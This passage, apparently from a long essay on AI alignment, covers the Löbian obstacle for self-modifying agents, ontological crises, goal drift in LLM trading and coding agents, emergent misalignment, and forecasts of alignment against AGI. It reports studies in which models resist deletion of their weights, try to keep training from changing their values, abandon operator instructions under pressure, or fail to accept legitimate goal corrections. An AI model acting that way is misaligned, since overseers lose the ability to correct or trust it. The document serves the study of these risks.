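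Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A tiling agent approves building agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest version, the agent acts only if it can prove, using a fixed set of mathematical rules, that the action serves its goal. It must decide whether to build a successor that thinks better but also acts only on such proofs.

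The agent can't check the successor's actions one at a time, because a useful successor will think of actions that the agent never would. The programmers of a strong chess program are in the same position, since they can't list its moves in advance. The agent therefore needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if it can prove that the action is safe.
2. If the successor can prove that an action is safe, the action is safe.
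3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can confirm step 1 by reading the successor's code. It cannot confirm step 2, because the successor uses the same mathematical rules as the agent, and the agent would have to use those rules to prove that they are reliable. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents this. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it as follows: for any system Σ at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic, if Σ ⊢ (Prov(X) → X), then Σ ⊢ X. In words, if the system can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true", it can prove X.

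Suppose an agent can prove that if it has a proof that deleting every backup is safe, then deleting every backup is safe. Löb's theorem implies that the agent can then prove that deleting every backup is safe. The same holds for every other action, so an agent that fully trusted its own proofs could prove that any action is safe, and its proofs would be worthless.

An agent can still vouch for rules weaker than its own, so it could build a successor that uses slightly weaker rules, which could do the same. Suppose the rules come in numbered levels and an agent can vouch only for levels below its own. An agent at level 100 could then have at most 100 generations of descendants, because the last, at level 0, couldn't approve a successor. Each generation can prove less than the one before, even though it is supposed to be more capable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

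The obstacle arises for an agent that acts only on proof, so it doesn't show that a self-improving AI must lose its goals. People trust their own arithmetic without proving that it is free of contradictions, and this rarely harms them. An agent with a looser standard of justification could approve successors easily, but its designers would need some other assurance that it wouldn't approve bad ones.

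### What later work repaired

Researchers found some solutions quickly. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the tiling paper describes two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's power to prove things falls below a level set at the start. It then offers another solution, which adds a formal notion of what an agent may assert. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the difficulty also arises outside AI. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself, and most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of them. The paper presents two alternatives that avoid the inconsistency.

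Another approach is to give up certainty. An agent that is 99.9% confident in its successor's reasoning hasn't claimed that everything it can prove is true. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport recount in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

In 2016, a group led by Scott Garrabrant at MIRI published logical induction, an account of how such confidence could work. The method assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improves them over time so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against them at limited risk. A reasoner that uses it learns to trust its own future probabilities, which repaired much of the theory of self-trust for beliefs. However, a successor with excellent beliefs can still pursue the wrong goal, and the method is far too slow for any real system.

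Demski and colleagues also note that Armstrong had not shown that agents using probabilities keep their properties. They sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility, including agents that use several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it learned what it now knows. It took about twelve years to get from the obstacle to these first results, which cover only idealized agents. That fits the view that the theory needs a lot of serial time, but so few people worked on it that we can't tell from the dates how much.

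Real AI systems are still very different from these agents. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) pointed out that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. Language models have since taken that shift much further, and they don't choose actions by proving theorems about them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the existing proofs of goal preservation as conditional results for idealized agents. It considers a system that revises its own procedure for choosing improvements. The new procedure might accept changes that the old one would have rejected, so developers have to recheck their guarantees after each revision. It is still unknown whether an AI built on language models would keep its goals through many such revisions.

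### When the AI's picture of the world changes

An AI could copy its goal perfectly and still become unable to tell what the goal refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an AI that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. The AI then learns quantum physics and replaces its model of the world with one in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all. Its goal still refers to the movement of atoms, so it can no longer tell which states of the world meet the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an agent's ontology is the set of things its model of the world contains.

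People have dealt with crises like this one. When scientists gave up the theory that heat was a fluid, people still wanted warm houses, because they could feel warmth before they had any theory of it. An AI whose goal exists only as a formula about atoms has no other way to identify what it wants if its theory of atoms changes.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. He looks for a way to match the two models' states so that their predictions agree as closely as possible when translated in either direction. A state in the new model is then worth as much as the old state it matches. If it partly matches several old states, its value is the average of theirs, weighted by how well each one matches.

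De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers there are five squares. The best translation his program found matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It splits the new middle square about equally between the old second and third squares. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as one would hope.

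The answer would have been less obvious with a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square, the translation would have given the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square a value of about 0.5. The programmers never thought about a fifth square, so they had no view on whether the middle square should be worth about half as much.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and would take too much computation for large ones. He rejects the alternative of giving the AI a goal about its own inputs, such as maximizing a reward signal. Such a goal would avoid the problem because it means the same thing whatever the AI believes about physics, but people care about the world outside the AI, and the AI might manipulate the signal.

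The same difficulty could affect human values. Suppose an AI has the goal of protecting each person's life and learns to run exact copies of human minds. It would have to decide whether deleting one of two identical copies kills somebody. The idea of "a person" developed in a world without copies, and people disagree about the answer. A good translation method could help the AI keep whatever its makers meant, but if they never considered the question, the AI couldn't use the method to work out what they would have meant. This part of goal stability therefore depends on the same philosophical work as value loading.

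### Goals that drift during a task

Whatever values a language model has are in its weights, the billions of numbers that also contain its knowledge and skills. It has no utility function that it could copy or protect. Users give it temporary goals in a prompt. Its behavior can change because the text it is working with grows longer, even though its weights stay the same.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this kind of change, which they call goal drift, in a simulated investment fund. Each agent had a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and traded shares over many simulated quarters. It also received emails and news articles that pushed it toward a competing goal, such as profit, but contained no instruction to change goals. The drift score is how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that an agent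 puts into suitable companies. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. The researchers ran each test 20 times with different random settings.

All four models drifted. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. A prompt that told agents to pursue only the assigned goal nearly eliminated the drift, but this prompt was less effective when an agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested correctly in all 240 runs of these tests, even after 64 quarters, though in the hardest tests it was sometimes slow to sell the shares it had bought.

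To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier work with an equally long history made of one repeated token (a small unit of text). The agents mostly drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main reason. When they filled the history with meaningless replies from the agent, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that agents partly imitate whatever they seem to have been doing, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

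Newer models are better at keeping their goals under pressure, but they can still drift when they take over from an agent that has drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with a clearer prompt, and every model except GPT-4o mini stayed on its goal for 30 steps. Then they let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had another model take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Some others recognized the correct goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the trading tests. If AI researchers hand unfinished work to their successors, even a well-aligned successor could continue a project that has already gone wrong.

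The same study found that some models kept a goal when they should have changed it. The researchers had a model maximize profits for 15 steps, then told it to minimize emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. When Sonnet 4.5 could reason at length before acting, it usually switched. A low drift score isn't always good, because developers need an AI that ignores pressure from stray emails but obeys a legitimate correction.

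It also matters whether a temporary goal conflicts with values from training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), three models each completed 12 programming tasks under an instruction that favored one value over another, with ten runs for each condition. In one case, the instruction was to save time by skipping a security check, while comments in the code favored security. GPT-5 mini went from obeying this instruction every time to violating it every time by the ninth task. When the instruction favored security and the comments favored speed, the model rarely violated the instruction.

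Saebo and colleagues infer that GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 hold values such as security and privacy more strongly than the opposing values they tested. This is mildly encouraging for value-preserving AGI, since the agents abandoned an instruction and kept something closer to a value. But an attacker could invent a security concern to make an agent disobey its operators. Grok Code Fast 1 also drifted away from privacy under pressure, so agents don't always keep the values that protect people.

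### Values that change with more training

Developers regularly train models further to improve a skill or adapt them to a job. A model's skills and values are in the same weights, so this training can change its values unintentionally. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that after they trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

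Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment from narrow training affects many kinds of answers, but some much more than others. They tried different training schedules on one narrow task to see if a model could learn it equally well with less misalignment, but found no strong example. They also found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which answers would become misaligned. A developer might use such predictions to decide what to test after each update.

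These results weaken the optimistic argument that human writing gives a model good values. If a small amount of later training can change those values, developers have to keep checking them. But Betley's experiment trained the model to do something harmful, so it doesn't show that ordinary training in mathematics or programming will damage a model's values. Developers can also test for this kind of damage before they release an update.

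Training can also affect how much a model tries to preserve. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on different answers to what "I" refers to. One version learned that it was its weights, another that it was its current running process, and others that they were their model family, goal or preferences. Each training set contained 1,200 short dialogues, with no statements about what the model wanted or ought to do.

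The models then became more protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. Those that identified with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject a proposal to delete the weights. The increase was 24 points for preferences and only 8 for goals. But when the models could carry only some of their attributes into a new system, those that identified with their goal put the goal first 46 points more often. They also agreed to be shut down and replaced by an identical copy in 95% of answers, compared with 47% for the original models.

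Hao and Ho's results resemble what Bostrom predicted about software that cares more about its goal than about any one copy of itself. But the tendency came from a small amount of training on descriptions, and the models had no goal to reason from. Developers might therefore be able to train it away, or might create it by accident. Hao and Ho also report that models with these self-concepts tended to design a successor as a continuation of themselves when they had control over it. The models were answering questions about imagined situations, so it is less clear what they would do with real control.

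Some models have also tried to prevent training from changing their values, which would protect bad values as well as good ones.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Two studies from November 2026 come closer to the self-modification that early theorists imagined, although their models change only text. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, tested its drafts in conversations and decided when to stop. In some of the 54 runs the model was given no purpose, in some it was asked to make itself happier, and in the rest it was asked to make itself better.

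Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and lasted through repeated revision, including one run in which GPT-4o rewrote its prompt about 100 times. This is some evidence against the idea that values quickly disappear when a model can edit them. But the values may have lasted because each model's weights, which produced them, never changed. Another limitation is that Stroganov measured what the prompts said, not whether the models behaved accordingly.

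The models were often poor judges of their own changes. Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward". In a blind comparison of answers written under old and new prompts, GPT-4o couldn't reliably tell the two apart in any of 20 cases. GPT-5.1 preferred the old prompt's answer in 8 of 18 cases and the new prompt's in 3. Claude Opus 4.5 did better, preferring the new answer in 7 of 10, and it always stopped revising on its own. To preserve its values, an agent has to recognize when a change would damage them, and some of these models couldn't tell whether a change had any effect.

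*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave agents different starting values and let some of them revise these values as they worked on programming problems. The gap between the highest and lowest average scores was three times as large among agents with fixed values as among agents that could revise theirs. Similar scores don't prove that the agents ended up with similar values, but on a preliminary reading, the revised values had become longer and more specific to the task. One explanation is that the agents adjusted their values toward whatever helped them score well. If that happened to an AI whose job was to make money or win a war, its values could come to serve that job.

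### Storing values for millions of years

Although values drifted in these experiments, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it feasible to preserve almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. In its scenario, a large institution, such as a world government, gives all its essential work to AGI systems. The paper claims only that people could do this with enough time and investment, not that they are likely to.

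Such an institution would store its values in whole minds, which can hold much more than a written constitution. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that new technology has created, but future generations could ask a stored AGI that had spent a long time discussing values with the institution's founders, or perhaps a computer emulation of a founder's brain.

Digital copies can also last without gradual decay. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of an error before the next check. If the institution keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 0.001%. More efficient error-correcting codes do better, and storing copies in many places protects them against earthquakes and fires. The calculation assumes the errors are independent,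 so it doesn't cover a flaw already in the original.

Error correction protects stored data, but an AI that acts in the world also has to learn, and learning could change its values even if the hardware works perfectly. Forethought acknowledges this and suggests several defenses. The institution could frequently reset its AI systems to a tested version. For a difficult decision, it could start fresh copies of the original AI, tell them the facts in different orders and see whether they agree. Systems that have learned less, and so are less likely to have drifted, could supervise those that have learned more. An institution that feared change above all could stop philosophical research or even technological progress.

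Forethought considers the arguments about storing information and defending a dominant institution solid, but is less certain about alignment and drift. It thinks it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate internal drift. It sees at least a 20% chance that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and is much more confident that one could be stable for millions of years on Earth.

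A dominant institution would also face an easier alignment problem than the general one. Its AIs need only human-level ability, and it could ban competing systems, so it could use slow and expensive safety methods. The supervisors would be at least as capable as the systems they test, so they could notice a flaw in a test before a system exploited it.

These advantages shrink if the institution wants its AIs to become more capable. Resetting a system restores its old abilities as well as its old values, so a more capable successor has no equally capable tested version to go back to. The supervisors might also have to judge a mind that understands more than they do. Forethought suggests improving the systems in small steps and having many fast testers check each stronger one, but this requires trust to carry over from one generation to the next. So copying could make it fairly easy to preserve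 the values of an AGI that stays as it is, without solving the problem of preserving them as it grows into a superintelligence. People who could accept a long period with limited AGI may need much less of the theory that Yudkowsky wanted.

### When the preserved values are wrong

Over long periods, even slow drift would destroy good values. Suppose an institution's values have a 1% chance of changing for the worse each century. The original values would have about a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but only about a 0.004% chance of lasting 100,000. Anyone who wants human values to shape the distant future therefore has a reason to want them preserved very reliably.

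The same methods would also preserve a mistake. If developers have an 80% chance of giving the system acceptable values, and nothing can change those values afterward, there is a 20% chance of a mistake that lasts as long as the institution does. Copying the values more reliably doesn't reduce that 20%, and it removes the chance that somebody corrects the mistake later.

No bad government has yet made itself permanent. Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich lasted 12 years before foreign armies defeated it. Rulers also die, and their successors may want something else. Forethought cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was the main source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but it also cites an analysis suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging. An institution run by AGI could remove several of these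 limits. Its systems wouldn't grow old, its soldiers and officials wouldn't rebel, and if it governed the whole world, there would be no foreign army to defeat it.

Lock-in could also happen gradually. A government might first invest enough in stability to last a few decades, then use that time to make itself last for centuries. It wouldn't need perfect technology at the start, and its leaders might not yet have decided which values to make permanent.

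Some stability could be worth having. People might want to make basic rights permanent, or to prevent anyone from ever locking in worse values. Forethought suggests an institution that resists all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This resembles Yudkowsky's early hope of keeping the procedure for revising moral views constant while the views change.

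It is hard to tell moral progress from drift. One proposed safeguard is to ask an earlier version of the AI whether a later version has abandoned a principle that the earlier one never wanted to give up. If people had built such an AI in 1800, the earlier version might well have judged that a later version opposed to slavery was corrupt, and the institution running the AI would have reset it. A more permissive test could have allowed that change, but it would also have let through some real corruption.

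## How estimates for alignment compare with forecasts of AGI

About 1,900 people on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have predicted when somebody will announce the first general AI system. Very few people have published a date for solving alignment, and most of those dates are goals or illustrations. One of the newest is in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by AI Futures Project in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and researchers spend the decade solving alignment. AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

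| Year | Who | Estimate | Target | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | Yudkowsky, on Arbital | At least 50% or two years longer than a careless project, whichever is less | A better than 25% chance of an aligned advanced AI | Rule of thumb |
| 2022 | Soares | At least 25 years | An aligned AGI | Illustration |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky | 100 years, with retries | An aligned AGI | Guess |
| 2022 | Bensinger | Decades of work with AGI | Full alignment with human values | Forecast |
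| 2022 | A few people at a meeting in London | By 2037 | Not defined | Forecast |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Four years, to mid-2027 | A superintelligence that follows human intent | Goal |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | More than 300 years, if researchers have only theory | An aligned superintelligence | Guess |
| 2026 | AI Futures Project | 2040 | An aligned superintelligence | Recommendation |

These estimates are for different goals, so averaging them would make little sense, and OpenAI's four years and Bensinger's decades could both be right. They also start from different dates. Soares counts from the beginning of the research, while most of Bensinger's decades come after the first AGI.

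### How a few guesses became 58.7%

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety. They drew their AGI timelines on a whiteboard, and the combined estimate was close to the one on Metaculus. Then they tried to draw timelines for alignment. Very few of them had ever thought about how long it would take, and the few timelines they drew ended in 2037.

A forum post about the meeting used this to estimate the probability that alignment will come before "weak" AGI, a less demanding milestone than AGI. The writers treated the date of alignment as a normal distribution with a mean of 2037 and a standard deviation of 10 years, which gives about a 68% chance that it falls between 2027 and 2047. They repeatedly drew one random date from this distribution and another from Metaculus's forecast for weak AGI, and alignment came first in 58.7% of the pairs.

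The 58.7% figure looks much more precise than the guesses behind it. Only some of the fourteen people gave a date, and nothing in the post supports a standard deviation of 10 years. If 2037 was the latest date anyone drew, a curve centered there gives a 50% chance to later dates. The post calls 2037 an optimistic choice, but an earlier center would have made the result even more optimistic.

They also didn't say what would count as solving alignment. Elsewhere in the post, they suggest asking 15 experts whether a proposed solution would make advanced AI improve human life, assuming nobody misuses it. The proposal would pass if the experts' average confidence was above a threshold such as 75% or 95%. That definition would be usable, but the people in London weren't asked to forecast it.

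One commenter objected that the calculation treats the two dates as independent. AI systems that help with research could bring both forward, and a slowdown in computing could push both back. The writers agreed that the dates probably affect each other, but said they had only meant to show how to do such a calculation.

The result also depended on a late forecast for AGI. This curve gives alignment only an even chance of arriving by 2037, so a result above 50% requires an AGI forecast with a lot of weight on later dates. Such a forecast was reasonable in April 2022, when Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines* gave 2037 as the median date for the first AGI.

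The post then used the curve to adjust the risk of catastrophe. Estimates of that risk from 24 researchers ranged from almost zero to 90% and averaged 28.7%. The post assumed that a solution to alignment would have a 90% chance of leading to a good outcome. For an AGI built in 2037, when the curve gives a 50% chance that alignment is solved, the adjusted risk is 28.7% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9), or about 16%. But most of those researchers had presumably already considered that somebody might solve alignment in time. If so, the adjustment counts that possibility twice.

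### The same calculation with newer forecasts

Forecasts of AGI have changed a lot since 2022. In October 2025, the median answer to Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2027, and the median for a companion question about general AI was June 2033. A year later, the Metaculus medians were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. The middle half of the general AI forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036, so even this large group is very uncertain.

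A February 2026 survey of 59 people who lead or think about work on existential risk gave a median forecast of 2033 for when AI could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Some said they would have given earlier dates if the question had left out physical work. One commenter complained that the organizers had mostly invited people with similar views.

The experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expect AGI much later, with a median of 2050, a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at forecasting, gave a median of 2047. The survey's definition is demanding because the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times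 the cost. Respondents were also forecasting when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it is built. These medians assume that the panel will agree by 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely.

If both dates follow normal curves, the chance that alignment comes first is

P(t_f < t_g) = Φ( (m_g − m_f) / √(s_f² + s_g² − 2ρ·s_f·s_g) ).

Here t_f and t_g are the dates of alignment and AGI, m_f and m_g are their means, s_f and s_g are their standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the dates. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If alignment is expected in 2037 ± 10 years and AGI in 2030.85 ± 5 years, and the dates are uncorrelated, the probability that alignment comes first is Φ(−6.15/11.18), or about 29%.

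The table keeps the 2022 alignment curve and changes only the AGI forecast. Its percentages are illustrative because they rely on the guess from London and assumed spreads of 5 or 15 years.

| AGI forecast | Median | Assumed spread | Alignment first, uncorrelated | Alignment first, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | September 2027 | 5 years | 20% | 14% |
| Metaculus, general AI | November 2030 | 5 years | 29% | 24% |
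| Survey of existential-risk leaders | 2033 | 5 years | 36% | 32% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | 15 years | 71% | 78% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | 15 years | 76% | 84% |

With the forecast that the 2022 post used, for weakly general AI, the chance that alignment comes before AGI is now 20% instead of 58.7%. Correlation between the two dates makes whichever event people expect first more likely to come first. The spreads of the forecasts matter less than their medians. The quartiles of the experts' forecast suggest a spread of about 19 years rather than 15, but this lowers the chance without correlation only from 76% to 73%.

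The 2022 curve has since become less plausible. It implies about a 16% chance that somebody would solve alignment by the end of 2026, and nobody has claimed to have done so. This possibility accounts for about half of the 29% in the table. If we rule out both dates falling before 2027, the chance that alignment comes before general AI drops from 29% to about 22%, and the median date for alignment moves to about 2039.

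Comparing a 2022 guess with a 2026 forecast may also understate the chance that alignment comes first. Between October 2025 and October 2026, forecasters moved their forecast for general AI about two and a half years earlier. With the alignment curve unchanged, this lowered the chance that alignment comes first from about 38% to 29%. But the participants in London hadn't yet seen ChatGPT, and some of them might now say that alignment will also come sooner. If they moved the mean to 2034, the chance would return to about 39%.

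The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone earlier than AGI, the "automated coder", which is reached when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the project estimated that AI had been progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. At 75% of that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Brendan Halstead, another member, gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, ten points below the estimate from the project's model, because he thought the model was too confident.

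These dates assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so a government slowdown wouldn't prove them wrong. An automated coder isn't an AGI, but it could speed up both capability and alignment research. Whether this changed which of the two dates came first would depend on how much checking each kind of research still needed.

### Whether the field is on track

Forecasters on Metaculus were much more pessimistic than the 2022 post. In April of that year, they gave a 10% chance that people would solve the control problem before the first AGI. The control problem includes alignment and other ways to keep an AI safe, such as restricting what it can do. On the Metaculus question *Will the control problem be solved*, which is about weak AGI, the median among 212 forecasters has since fallen to 1%. The mean is 4.5%, so a few forecasters are much more hopeful than the rest.

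Some of this pessimism is about how soon weak AGI could arrive. If it arrives in 2027, even people who expect alignment to be solved in ten years should answer "no". The 1% therefore isn't an estimate for a system that can do nearly all intellectual work, let alone for superintelligence.

In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, forecasters give a 1% chance that the company will announce success with superintelligence alignment by June 2027, roughly the deadline of its four-year plan. OpenAI closed the team working on the plan in 2024, so the low figure may reflect the closure more than the difficulty of the problem.

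Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025) comes closer to asking whether the field will be ready. Thirty-three forecasters expected about 31% of the experts to call the alignment techniques of 2029 sufficient. They were very unsure, and the middle half of their forecast ran from 16% to 52%. The estimate later fell to about 20%.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the views of about 125 alignment researchers. When asked whether research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, they most often answered "somewhat disagree". Most didn't expect AGI within five years, so short timelines alone don't explain their pessimism. Roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development.

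Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all the participants through a post on LessWrong, whose readers worry about AI more than most people do. Only about 40% of them had worked on alignment for at least two years. The survey also came before the progress in 2025 that made Leike more optimistic.

CaML, a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, ran a more recent poll that covers only part of the problem. *What is the alignment community thinking* reports that 3 of 73 respondents agreed that research on s-risks (possible futures with enormous amounts of suffering) was on track in 2026. In the same poll, 84% expected deceptive AIs to be able to hide unwanted behavior from tools that examine their internal workings. A panel of 14 researchers was more evenly divided about this, but most of them focused on s-risks, so the panel didn't represent the field either.

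Some researchers have become much more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw no point in more speculative work. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. For this estimate, he assumed no further progress on alignment.

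Garriga-Alonso's main reason is that people can fail many times and still recover. He thinks no new model will suddenly be able to defeat everyone else, because models are expensive and improve gradually. Others in the article answer that the hardest part hasn't begun. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says using AI to oversee stronger AI has worked better than he expected, but that much of this will stop working once models are far more capable than people.

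The evidence suggests that most alignment researchers didn't think the field was on track in 2024, and that some well-informed people now think its work is nearly finished. A new survey would be much more useful if it asked for a separate date for each alignment target, because Garriga-Alonso could reasonably say that a task-limited AGI is almost aligned already, while Bensinger says CEV is decades away.

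### Delays long enough to matter

If AGI is likely to come first, people could try to delay it. In the illustration where general AI arrives in November 2030, a two-year delay raises the chance that alignment comes first from 29% to about 36%, and a ten-year delay raises it to about 63%. This assumes that alignment research continues at the same speed during the delay.

In September 2026, Amodei called for the leading developers to slow down, which he thought could gain an extra year or two. That would cover the two extra years in Yudkowsky's rule, if the field needs only the minimum and uses the time well. It wouldn't be enough for any of the estimates that run to decades, unless AI systems did most of the research.

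The plan in *AI 2040* would gain about ten years. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, under which several companies in different countries would build more capable systems slowly. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, wants the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". He and his colleagues hope the extra time will help governments make policy and prevent a few companies or countries from gaining too much power.

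A delay until 2040 would cover the London estimate with three years to spare, but Soares's 25 years of sequential research, starting in 2022, would last until 2047. If AI could shorten his 25 years to seven, as in the earlier example where people do 20% of the work, a decade would be enough. The plan therefore works best if automated research is fairly successful but still needs years of careful checking.

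*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), proposes halting dangerous advances in AI capability until development can continue without catastrophic risks such as human extinction, war between major powers and misuse by malicious people. The halt would have no fixed length. If it held, researchers could have 25 years, or 100, to work on alignment.

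Even a ban on AGI might not allow enough time for alignment by every long estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that 300 years of theory would be enough. Bensinger wants decades of work with AGI, which a ban would prevent, so a ban would help his approach mainly by giving researchers longer to make a first, task-limited AGI safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest using a halt to make human researchers more intelligent. If treatments worked on adults, this might shorten the chain of research, much as economic growth does in Grace's argument. If they worked only on embryos, the first enhanced researchers would probably need at least 20 years to grow up and learn the field. A slowdown of one or two years would be far too short for either kind of treatment, and ten years would be enough only for treatments that work on adults.

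### The case against slowing down

People who think that current methods will work have little reason to accept a delay. If Garriga-Alonso is right, the field will keep learning from ordinary failures, and a ten-year slowdown would mostly postpone the benefits of AI. Some alignment research may also require studying more capable models. In that case, slowing capability would slow alignment too, and the 63% in the illustration would be too high.

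Waiting could lead to a very large number of preventable deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If, as an extreme case, an aligned superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, a ten-year delay would result in about 600 million deaths, equal to roughly 7% of everyone alive. If we counted only people alive today, the delay would be worth it only if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 7 percentage points.

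Someone who accepts Dalrymple's estimate of 5% to 8% would have almost no reason to support a ten-year delay on these terms. The existential-risk leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100, so a delay could reduce the risk by much more. The threshold also depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to about 0.7 percentage points if superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, and far lower if we count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

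Greenblatt thinks a serious effort could reduce the existential risk from misalignment a lot. Transformer reports his estimate that it could fall to 7% with international coordination and a large investment in safety. Stuart Russell also thinks safe AI is possible but doubts that companies will build it without regulation. These views support more effort as well as more time. A two-year delay in which a company doubles its alignment staff could help more than a five-year delay in which nothing else changes.

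Opponents also doubt that a slowdown would last. Companies and governments have strong economic and military reasons to break an agreement, or to leave it once they are ahead. A commenter on *AI 2040* said the plan expects its treaty to fall apart eventually, and so would slow capability only as long as alignment research gets further ahead of it. If companies kept buying chips during the slowdown, they could advance very quickly when it ended. The commenter added that the plan seems to assume small groups are unlikely to find a way to build superintelligence without much computing power, an important assumption that the commenter largely agreed with.

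A slowdown would not remove every danger, either. Another critic pointed out that even without superintelligence, people could gradually lose control through ordinary competition, or a few could gain extreme power. Enforcing a halt for decades might also require a powerful international authority, which would raise Porter's objection that whoever prevented all other AGIs would in effect be a world government.

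An open-ended halt also needs a test for when to end it. MIRI's proposal would end the halt when AI development no longer carries catastrophic risks, but researchers disagree about what evidence would show that. Governments might be able to end the halt within a decade if they required only a safe task-limited AGI, but it could last for generations if they required full alignment with human values. They would have to agree on an alignment target before they could estimate how long the halt would last.
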